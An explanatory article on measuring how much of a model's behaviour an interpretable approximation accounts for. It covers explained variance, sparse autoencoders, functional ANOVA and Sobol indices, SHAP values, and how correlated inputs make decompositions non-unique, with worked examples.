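# How much of a model's behavior an interpretable approximation accounts for

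## Measuring how much of a model an approximation explains

Interpretability is the study of how trained machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs. A large language model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes, more than anyone could follow, so most interpretability methods use a simpler approximation of the model. This may be a short formula, a chart of how the output changes with one input, a list of the internal parts that matter for a task, or a sentence describing what one part responds to. The approximation matches the model on some inputs and in some respects, and researchers often report how closely it matches as a percentage.

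People who see only a simplified version of a model can mistake it for the whole model. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: how much each feature contributed, the smallest set of changes that would raise the score to a target, and curves showing how the score would change as a single feature varied. The participants mostly read correctly what each explanation showed. But all nine used the curves to rank the features by importance, which the curves do not show, and seven assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important. They rarely concluded that the answer was missing, and seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably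 correct them. The sample was small, but in a later online study with 316 participants, a chatbot that stated the limits of an explanation helped people notice such errors.

Specialists work with partial explanations too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for tracing the steps by which the company's language model, Claude, arrives at an answer. It acknowledges that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the total computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends using models that are simple from the start because of gaps of this kind. If a simple model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the original in the other 10% of cases, and a person facing one decision cannot tell whether it is one of those cases. For models that are not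 simple, the alternative is to measure how much the explanation misses.

### The residual and the explained share

Let f be the model, or the numerical output of some part of it, and let g be the approximation, the simpler function that stands in for f. On an input x, the residual is f(x) − g(x). To summarize the residuals in one number, a researcher has to average them over some collection of inputs, each with a frequency. That collection is the reference distribution. Three formulas follow, with every average taken over it:

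variance of f = average of (f(x) − mean of f)²

fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) = average of (f(x) − g(x))² ÷ variance of f

explained share = 1 − FVU

The variance is in the denominator because it is the error of the simplest approximation, a constant equal to the mean of f. An explained share of zero means that g has the same error as this constant, and a share of one means that g is exact on the reference distribution. A negative share means that g has a larger error than the constant. Statisticians call this quantity R². If f outputs a list of numbers instead of a single number, the squared length of the difference replaces the squared difference.

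Suppose that a model scores four equally common types of loan applicant, and that a simple rule approximates the scores:

| Applicant | Model f | Squared distance from mean | Approximation g | Residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The variance is 10 and the mean squared residual is 1, so the FVU is 0.1 and the explained share is 90%. The rule is exact for three applicants and wrong about the fourth. A rule that missed every applicant by one point would also have an explained share of 90%, so the share doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Constant errors also lower it. A rule that scored everyone three points too low would rank the applicants in the same order as the model but have an explained share of only 10%. "Explained"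 here means only "predicted", and the rule may compute its scores by a method that has nothing in common with the model's.

### Four choices behind a percentage

The 90% rests on four choices, and changing any one of them changes the figure while f and g stay the same.

- The thing explained may be an output, an internal quantity or the model's error on a task: if it is the decision to approve scores of 8 or more, the rule agrees with the model on 75% of applicants and misses the only approval.
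- The reference distribution sets how much each input counts: if type D makes up 70% of applicants and the other types 10% each, the explained share falls to 64% (a mean squared residual of 2.8 against a variance of 7.84).
- The error measure sets how heavily large misses weigh: with absolute differences in place of squared ones, the average error is 0.5 against 3 for the constant, and the percentage is 83%.
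- The baseline is whatever counts as zero percent: if it is a guess of zero for everyone instead of the mean, its squared error is 35, and the percentage rises to 97%.

All of these figures are arithmetically correct. Somebody who wanted a flattering one could report 97% without improving the rule at all.

### What there is to explain in a language model

In a language model, f could be many things besides a single score. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from earlier ones. An activation is the vector the model computes at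 one layer for one token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP consists of neurons, which each compute a single number. Neurons would be the natural pieces to explain one by one, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual obstacle, that a single neuron fires for unrelated inputs. How often this happens came into dispute in 2026.

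Attention and MLP components add their outputs to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. The running total, which is the token's initial vector plus all the component outputs added so far, is called the residual stream. This view of transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this sum lets researchers divide the computation into contributions from individual components. Despite its name, the residual stream is part of the model and is unrelated to the residual f − g.

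After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, so lower is better. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities, p and q, differ, regardless of which token actually came next. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only if the two sets are identical.

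Loss and KL divergence can give different results for the same replacement. Suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a copy with one part replaced gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the first token comes next, both versions have a loss of 0.69, so the replacement appears to have no effect. But the KL divergence is 0.11, because the copy assigns different probabilities to the other two tokens.

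### Sparse autoencoders

The approximation of activations that researchers have measured most is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Here f is the activation x, and g is the SAE's reconstruction of it, written x̂. The motivation for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as the idea that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, as long as each feature is active only rarely. An SAE can find more directions than there are dimensions, unlike older techniques such as principal component analysis.

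The basic version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it apart from the choice of letters, has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a second offset c. ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. The output, z, is a list of strengths, one for each of the SAE's latents, which are the entries in its dictionary. Each latent has a direction, stored as a column of the matrix D. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, sums the results and adds b back.

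Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the loss small. The first term is the squared residual. The second is the sum of the strengths times a constant λ. Because every active latent adds to the loss, most latents stay at zero on most tokens. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the useful latents. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss.

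The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The average number of latents active per token, called L0, was between 80 and 320.

L0 has to be limited because a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions can copy any activation exactly if it can use all its entries at once. The explained share would then be 100%, but the result would be no easier to read than the original activation. The hope behind sparsity is that a short list of active latents will be a list of recognizable things. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the intuition that all the text on the internet spans a great many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few of them. But sparsity does not guarantee readable latents.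 Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own entry, and it would have no structure to learn from. An SAE's explained share therefore means little without its L0 and dictionary size.

The explained share also depends on which activation the SAE reconstructs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one public family of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, all with about 16,000 latents. On the same prompts, it measured an FVU of 0.06 at layer 0 (94% explained) and 0.53 at layer 22 (47% explained). Papers also use different formulas. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the length of the residual by the length of the activation, without squaring the lengths or subtracting the mean activation.

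### Prediction, replacement and understanding

The percentage reported for an approximation g may measure how well g predicts f, how well the model still works when g replaces f, or how much of g a person understands.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, directly test how well an explanation predicts a model's output. They add up the effects that the explanation assigns to each feature and compute R² against the model's output on data that the explanation method never saw. In the main version of the test, they fit only a constant, because a flexible learner given the same explanation could find patterns that the explanation does not contain, which would inflate the explanation's score.

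An SAE's explained share is also a prediction score, and a high one does not show that the SAE has found the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four kinds reached an explained share of about 71%, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

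Replacement is a separate test because the rest of the model may depend heavily on something that contributes little to the variance. A researcher runs the model, swaps an activation for its reconstruction, and measures the change in cross-entropy loss or the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues did this with an SAE of 16 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4, the altered model scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% is the model with that activation set to zero. Yet it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a dictionary can be sparse and appealing to read while playing no part in the behavior under study, and recommends testing both the representation and the behavior.

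Neither test involves a person. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their score measures what a fixed formula can extract from an explanation, and that finding out what people can extract takes experiments in which people try to predict the model's behavior. With SAEs, part of the difficulty is that nobody can read tens of thousands of latents by hand. Peng and colleagues describe the usual workaround. A language model compares texts on which a latent is strong with texts on which it is weak, and describes what the strong ones share. A language model then marks whether the described concept is present in new texts, and researchers check how well the marks agree with the latent's actual strengths. The description is itself an approximation of a single latent, with its own residual.

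## Splitting a function's variance into main effects and interactions

Some approximations can't reach an explained share of 100%, even with the best possible fit. For example, a set of charts with one curve per input can fully reproduce a model only if no input's effect depends on the values of the others. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) gives the exact limit for approximations of this kind. It splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each input and an interaction for each group of two or more inputs, and it assigns each main effect and interaction a share of the function's variance.

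Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 to study a class of statistical estimates, and I. M. Sobol proposed it in 1969 for numerical integration, according to *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020). *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bastian and Rabitz, 2018) traces the idea back to Ronald Fisher's work of 1921.

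### From averages to components

Suppose that f has d inputs that vary independently, so that knowing one says nothing about the others. The decomposition has one component for every subset of the inputs. With three inputs there are eight:

f(x1, x2, x3) = f∅ + f1 + f2 + f3 + f12 + f13 + f23 + f123

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out all eight. Each one comes from averages of f that hold some inputs fixed and let the rest vary over the reference distribution:

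f∅ = average of f over all inputs

f1(x1) = average of f with x1 fixed − f∅

f12(x1, x2) = average of f with x1 and x2 fixed − f1(x1) − f2(x2) − f∅

Each larger component is likewise found by fixing the inputs in its subset, averaging f over the others, and subtracting the components of all the smaller subsets inside it. The last component, f123, is whatever remains, so the components sum exactly to f.

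Suppose f = 2x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. When x1 is +1, f is 5 or −1, averaging 2. When x1 is −1, f is −3 or −1, averaging −2. The overall mean is 0, so the main effect of x1 is 2x1. The same steps give x2 as the main effect of x2, and the remaining term, 2x1x2, is the interaction.

| x1 | x2 | f | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
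|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Variance | | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The components match the three terms of the formula here only because each input averages to zero. Suppose that a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that f is their product ab. Then a and b both have main effects, even though the formula looks like a pure interaction, because f averages ½ when either input is 1 and 0 when that input is 0. The two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 1/16, so the main effects explain two thirds of the function's variance. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) use the function |x1| × x2 to warn that the decomposition does not necessarily recover the original formula.

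### Why the variances add up

In the table, the variances of the three components add up to the variance of f. The main effects explain 5/9 of it, or 56%, and the interaction explains 4/9, or 44%.

This works for any function of independent inputs because each component averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) uses this property to define the decomposition. In the interaction column, the values are 2 and −2 when x1 is +1, and −2 and 2 when x1 is −1, so they average to zero in both cases.

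The product of two different components, such as f1 and f12, averages to zero, a property called orthogonality. This is because at least one input, here x2, belongs to only one of them. Averaging over x2 first leaves f1 unchanged and turns f12 into zero. The variance of f is the average of (f − f∅)², and expanding this square gives the square of every component plus a product for every pair. The products average to zero, so the variance of f is the sum of the components' variances.

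The argument fails if the inputs depend on each other, because the distribution of x2 would then change with x1. With dependent inputs, the components are only "hierarchically" orthogonal (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026), and their variances need not add up to the total. With independent inputs, the decomposition is also unique, according to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025).

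### Sobol indices

Dividing a component's variance by the variance of f gives its Sobol index. Two indices summarize the role of a single input:

first-order index of x1 = variance of f1 ÷ variance of f

total index of x1 = summed variance of every component that includes x1 ÷ variance of f

An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that an approximation can explain using only that input. Its total index is the share that would be lost without that input. In the example, x1 has a first-order index of 4/9 and a total index of 8/9, and x2 has 1/9 and 5/9. For both inputs, the difference between the two indices is 4/9, which is the share due to their interaction.

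An input can have a first-order index of zero and still matter, so ranking inputs by their first-order indices can lead someone to discard one that the function depends on. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) uses a standard test case, the Ishigami function, sin(x1) + 7 sin²(x2) + 0.1 x3⁴ sin(x1). The main effects of x1 and x2 explain 31% and 44% of its variance. The main effect of x3 explains none, because x3 appears only in a term multiplied by sin(x1), which averages to zero. The interaction of x3 with x1 explains the remaining 24%.

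The total indices add up to more than 1 if there are interactions, since each interaction counts once for every input in it. Their sum is the mean dimension, the average number of inputs in a component, weighted by variance. In the worked example it is 13/9. Hoyt and Owen (2023) note in *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* that if the mean dimension is 1 + ε, an additive function explains at least 1 − ε of the variance, so interactions account for at most ε. In the example the lower bound is 5/9, which is exactly the share an additive function explains.

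### The ceiling on simple explanations

An additive approximation is a constant plus one function for each input. A pairwise approximation also has functions of two inputs. The best additive approximation is the sum of the ANOVA components that involve at most one input, and the best pairwise approximation is the sum of those that involve at most two. Sobol′ proves that the FVU of such a sum is one minus the total of its components' Sobol indices.

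No sum g of functions of at most K inputs each has a lower mean squared error than the shortened sum. The residual of the shortened sum consists of components with more than K inputs. Each component includes some input that a given function in g lacks, so the product of the component and that function averages to zero, for the same reason as before. The mean squared error of g is therefore the error of the shortened sum plus the mean squared difference between g and the shortened sum, which is never negative. Hoyt and Owen state the result for additive functions, and Bastian and Rabitz state it for any order.

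No approximation limited to the same kinds of terms as the shortened sum can explain more of the variance than the shortened sum does. For f = 2x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, a weighted sum of the inputs, a points-based scorecard or a sum of two curves, one per input, can explain at most 56% of the variance, even with more data or a better fitting method.

The ceiling can be as low as zero. Let three independent inputs equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f be their product, x1x2x3. This is a parity function, which equals +1 if an even number of inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Fixing any one or two inputs leaves f equally likely to be +1 or −1, so every main effect and pairwise interaction is zero, and all of the variance belongs to the three-way interaction. The best additive and pairwise approximations are both the constant 0, which explains 0% of the variance. A chart of the average output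 against any input is a flat line, even though changing any single input reverses the output. A parity function of d inputs has a ceiling of zero for every order up to d − 1.

These ceilings depend on how the inputs and output are defined. If we count the product x1x2x3 as an input, the parity function is a main effect of that input, and a one-input chart explains all of it. The scale of the output also matters. Sobol′ gives the example of a product of eight factors, each depending on one input, with two strong inputs and six weak ones. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each strong input and 0.021 for each weak one, so an additive approximation explains 78% of the variance. Adding pairwise interactions raises this to 98%. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same function is exactly additive on a logarithmic scale. Similarly, a classifier can be additive in its log-odds but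 have interactions in its probabilities.

### Estimating the components

Researchers can't work out the averages for a trained model by hand, so they estimate them from random samples. The total index is the easiest to estimate. For x1, they draw a random input, run the model, redraw x1 alone, run the model again, and record the squared change in the output. Half of the average squared change equals the summed variance of all components that include x1. In the worked example, redrawing x1 flips its sign half the time. A flip changes f by 8 if x2 is +1 and by nothing if x2 is −1, so the average squared change is 64 ÷ 4 = 16. Half of that is 8, and dividing by the total variance of 9 gives a total index of 8/9.

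For the first-order index, Sobol′ redraws every input except x1, averages the product of the old and new outputs, and subtracts the squared mean.

For a model with d inputs, estimating one total index for each input takes d + 1 model runs per random draw. The full decomposition has 2^d components, one for each subset of the inputs, so ten inputs give 1,024 components and fifty give more than a thousand trillion. High-order components are also harder to estimate accurately, since each estimate depends on subtracting many others. Herren and colleagues point out that these methods come from engineering, where they are typically applied to simulations that are slow to run but have few inputs, whereas machine-learning models run quickly and often have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

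Most methods therefore stop at a low order. A function of fifty inputs has only 1,276 components if interactions stop at pairs. Potts and Schmischke (2021), in *Interpretable Approximation of High-Dimensional Data*, choose a cutoff, fit the components below it, and check the result on test data. They caution that low order cannot be assumed for every problem, although numerical experiments have found it in many applications. Bastian and Rabitz say that interactions of up to three inputs are enough in most applications, especially for physical systems whose inputs are meaningful quantities.

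A function's form does not always show the order of its interactions. Hoyt and Owen studied functions that depend only on the distance between the input and a fixed center. They found that one common family, the multiquadrics, becomes almost perfectly additive as the number of inputs d grows, while another, the Gaussians, can have any mean dimension between 1 and d. The order of a trained network's interactions therefore has to be measured. Herren and colleagues describe a search that adds components from the lowest order upward until their combined variance reaches a preset share of the total. If the search does not stop early, the model probably has important high-order interactions.

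When a model takes a lot of computation to run, researchers can fit a faster substitute to a limited number of runs and compute the indices from that. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2023) contrasts this approach with direct sampling. The indices then describe the substitute, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the model. Limmer and colleagues train a neural network whose exact averages can be computed from its values at the corners of the input range. With five inputs, this takes 32 evaluations, while a standard numerical method can need at least 10,000. The number of corners doubles with each added input, and they report satisfactory speed and stability only up to about ten inputs.

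Another option is to fit a model with only low-order terms. A generalized additive model is a sum of one-input curves, and many recent versions add pairwise terms. Hu and colleagues describe a well-known example, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The EBM first builds a curve for each input from many shallow decision trees, which split on that input alone and each correct the errors of the trees before them. It then tests every pair of inputs with a crude model that has one value for each of four quadrants, ranks the pairs by how much the crude model reduces the remaining error, and fits two-input trees to the top pairs only. People can see the whole model by plotting every term as a curve or a heat map.

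The fitted terms are not necessarily ANOVA components, because a pairwise term may contain main effects, as the product ab did above. Hu and colleagues recommend a "purification" step that moves any main effects out of the pairwise terms and into the curves without changing the total prediction.

When an additive model is fitted to a black-box model's outputs, the share of variance it explains on new inputs estimates how much of the black box's behavior is low-order. A poor fit can make this estimate too low. Good performance by an additive model fitted to the original data instead shows that a low-order model can do the task, but the black box may still do it differently.

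### Low-order models against black boxes

Most published comparisons are of the second kind. Limmer and colleagues decomposed their special network on three test functions and three real datasets, and measured the decomposition's error when it was cut off at each order. They also trained an ordinary neural network for comparison. The figures are root-mean-square errors on test data, so lower is better.

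| Problem | Main effects only | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All interactions | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami function | 0.0506 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.0159 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Piston | 0.0394 | 0.0162 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.167 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Power plant output | 0.0595 | 0.0577 | 0.0574 | 0.0573 | 0.0533 |
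| Concrete strength | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.074 |

Pairwise interactions are enough for the Ishigami and circuit functions, while the piston function needs higher orders. On the power plant data, interactions make almost no difference. The concrete results probably aren't evidence for interactions, because a separately trained additive network had an error of 0.071 on the same data, slightly lower than that of the ordinary network with all its interactions. Limmer and colleagues found that their method did badly with little data and many inputs, which would explain its high error on the concrete data.

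Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of pairwise model, including EBM, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and isn't limited to pairwise interactions. They generated data from known formulas and added noise with a variance of 0.25, so a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 0.25. One formula had 45 pairwise interactions and none of higher order. With independent inputs and datasets of 500,000 examples, the pairwise models had errors of 0.259–0.263 on this formula, while XGBoost's extra flexibility was a disadvantage and its error was 0.349.

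On a formula with two three-way terms, XGBoost had an error of 0.337 and the pairwise models had errors of 0.553–0.570. Most of this difference comes from the formula itself. Its three-way components, which no pairwise model can capture, have a variance of roughly 0.3. The pairwise models' errors were about 0.3 above the noise, so they were already close to the best a pairwise model can do. The whole function has a variance of around 14, and the three-way components make up only about 2% of it. A pairwise explanation can thus explain 98% of the function's variance and still have more than three times the black box's error, once the noise is subtracted from both.

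The same researchers also predicted which home loans would run into trouble, using more than 50 inputs and a million observations. The probability that a model ranked a randomly chosen troubled loan as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one was 0.861 for XGBoost and 0.850–0.856 for the pairwise models. This small difference is a good reason for a bank to choose one of the readable pairwise models. It is weaker evidence about what XGBoost computes, because two models can rank loans about equally well overall and disagree about many individual loans.

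### How SHAP values divide up interactions

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a popular method for explaining individual predictions. It gives each input a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

One way to calculate SHAP values is to start from the average output, reveal the inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. An input's SHAP value is the average of its changes over all orders. In the worked example with both inputs at +1, the output is 5 and the average is 0. If x1 comes first, the expected output goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5, so x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 3. If x2 comes first, it goes from 0 to 1 and then to 5, so x2 contributes 1 and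 x1 contributes 4. The SHAP values are the averages, 3 for x1 and 2 for x2.

Herren and colleagues show how these numbers relate to the ANOVA components. For three independent inputs:

SHAP value of x1 = f1 + ½(f12 + f13) + ⅓ f123

The inputs involved in an interaction share it equally. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) also use this general result in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. In the example, the main effects are 2 and 1 and the interaction is 2, so each input receives its main effect plus 1.

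After this division, the SHAP values don't show which part came from the interaction. The function 3x1 + 2x2 also outputs 5 when both inputs are +1, with the same SHAP values of 3 and 2, but it is entirely additive, while the original function is only 56% additive. Parity is a more extreme case. Main effects explain none of its variance, yet when all three inputs are +1, each has a SHAP value of ⅓, the same as for the additive function (x1 + x2 + x3) ÷ 3.

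The Shapley formula guarantees that SHAP values add up to the prediction for every model, including models with interactions. Herren and colleagues note that if a model has no interactions, its SHAP values are its main effects, but SHAP values that add up to the prediction do not imply that interactions are absent.

SHAP values for many predictions contain more information than those for a single prediction. If a model of independent inputs is additive, the SHAP value of x1 depends on x1 alone. In the worked example, x1 = +1 has a SHAP value of 3 when x2 is +1 and 1 when x2 is −1, which reveals an interaction. The spread in these values understates the size of the interaction. SHAP assigns half of the interaction to each input, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the variances of the two halves add up to 2, while the full interaction has a variance of 4.

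The first-order Sobol indices sum to the additive share of the variance. For single predictions, Fumagalli and colleagues describe extensions of SHAP that report separate values for groups of inputs up to a chosen size. These are the ordinary SHAP values if the maximum size is one, and the ANOVA components if groups of every size are allowed, which means reading 2^d values for d inputs.

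## Why the split is not unique: correlated inputs and the choice of distribution

Functional ANOVA splits a function in exactly one way when the inputs are independent and their distribution is known. Real cases rarely meet both conditions. Inputs such as income and education are correlated, the analyst partly chooses the distribution, and fitting programs often print terms that are not ANOVA components. Each of these can change how much of a model's behavior seems to come from main effects, interactions or a particular input, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

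### Moving effects between terms

Let a and b be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let f = a OR b, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. An additive model with a pairwise term can represent f in many ways. One version has no main effects, and its interaction equals f. Another has the main effects a and b, and an interaction that subtracts 1 when both inputs are 1. The ANOVA version has a constant of 0.75, and each main effect is −0.25 when its input is 0 and 0.25 when it is 1.

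| a | b | f | Interaction, if there are no main effects | Interaction, if the main effects are a and b | Interaction in the ANOVA version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |

A reader of the first version would conclude that neither input matters on its own, while a reader of the second would conclude that both do and that their effects partly cancel when the inputs occur together. Statisticians call the terms non-identifiable because the data and the stated constraints do not determine them uniquely.

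In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show that AND and OR have the same interaction apart from its sign. Removing the main effects from either one leaves exclusive or (XOR), which depends only on whether the inputs differ. With continuous inputs, too, the same function can look additive or interactive depending on how it is written. For example, x1 + x2 + x1x2 looks mostly additive, but the equivalent formula (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1 looks like pure interaction. If the inputs are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the main effects explain two thirds of the variance in either form.

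Lengerich and colleagues give an algorithm for purification, the step that moves main effects out of the pairwise terms. It works on models built from decision trees, where a pairwise term is a table with one row for each range of the first input and one column for each range of the second:

1. Compute the average of each row, weighting each cell by how common it is. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the first input's main effect.
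2. Do the same for each column and the second input's main effect.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the average of each main effect into the constant.

Every step adds to one term exactly what it subtracts from another, so the predictions never change. In the first version of OR, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 1), with averages of 0.5 and 1. Subtracting these leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting those gives the ANOVA interaction in the table. With equal weights, one pass is enough. With unequal weights, subtracting the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again. Strong correlation makes more passes necessary, although in the researchers' tests on random tables the first pass made almost all of the change. For models with larger interactions, the algorithm starts with the largest and works down.

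The effect on real models can be large. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude assigned the highest prices to locations in the Pacific Ocean. This came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco and disappeared after purification. Lengerich and colleagues also reexamined a study that had cast doubt on whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can learn interactions. The study used simulated genetic data from several formulas. After purification, the formula labeled "synergistic" had an interaction as strong as that of the one labeled "interaction only", but its main effects were three times as strong. The study had therefore varied the main effects, although it seemed to vary the interactions.

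Purification makes the split unique only after someone has chosen the weights. The researchers trained models to imitate COMPAS, a score courts use in bail decisions to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. When they purified the models with equal weights, with the observed frequencies and with a blend of the two, the strength of the main effects varied considerably.

### The same function under different distributions

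Weights matter even when the inputs are independent. Take the product of two 0/1 inputs again, f = x1x2, but let each input be 1 with probability p instead of one half. With x1 fixed, the average of f is p × x1, so the main effect of x1 is p(x1 − p), which has a variance of p³(1 − p). The main effect of x2 has the same variance. The interaction is (x1 − p)(x2 − p), with a variance of p²(1 − p)². The variance of f is p²(1 − p²), and dividing the two main effects by it gives

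share explained by main effects = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

| p | Variance of f | Both main effects | Interaction | Share explained by main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1539 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |

Changing x1 nearly always changes the output when both inputs are usually 1, so a chart of x1 alone predicts f well, but it seldom changes the output when both are usually 0, because x2 is probably 0. The interaction has the same variance at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9, but the main effects have 81 times as much variance at 0.9. So whether a model is "95% additive" depends on the population as well as the model. A bank that measured 95% on its current customers could measure 18% in a new market with the same model.

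Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of the data as the correct one, but note that it is seldom known. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) points out that when an analyst has several candidate distributions, each may give a different decomposition. It adds that the analyst can restore uniqueness by assigning the candidates probabilities, which combines them into a single mixture.

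Mixing populations creates a new difficulty, because inputs that are independent within each population are usually dependent in the mixture. Suppose half the cases come from a population with p = 0.1 and half from one with p = 0.9. If x1 is 1, the case probably comes from the second population, so x2 is probably 1 too. The correlation between x1 and x2 in the mixture is 0.64.

### What correlation breaks

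Let f = x1 + x2, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the two match 90% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The output is 2 or −2 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 3.6. The output averages 1.8 when x1 is +1 and −1.8 when x1 is −1. The best prediction from x1 alone therefore has a variance of 1.8² = 3.24, which is 90% of the total. By symmetry, x2 alone also explains 90%. Once x2 is known, x1 adds the remaining 10%.

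When the inputs to an additive function are independent, each input's share is the same whether it comes first or last. Here x1's share is 90% if it comes first and 10% if it comes last, and the two first-order indices add up to 180%.

The averaging recipe for independent inputs also fails. It gives main effects of 1.8x1 and 1.8x2, which add up to too much, so an interaction of −0.8(x1 + x2) is needed to correct the total. This interaction's variance is 64% of the total, even though the function is just a sum. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, derive the same kind of spurious interaction for any weighted sum of two correlated, normally distributed inputs.

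The usual fix is a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires the product of each component with any function of only some of its inputs to average to zero. The interaction f12 must be orthogonal to every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone, so it contains nothing that a main effect could express. But f1 and f2 do not have to be orthogonal to each other. For f = x1 + x2, the components are then the two terms x1 and x2, with an interaction of zero.

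According to Ferrere and colleagues, the principle appears in Charles Stone's 1994 work, and Giles Hooker turned it into an explicit optimization problem in 2007. Hooker chooses the components that together minimize the mean squared error, subject to the orthogonality conditions.

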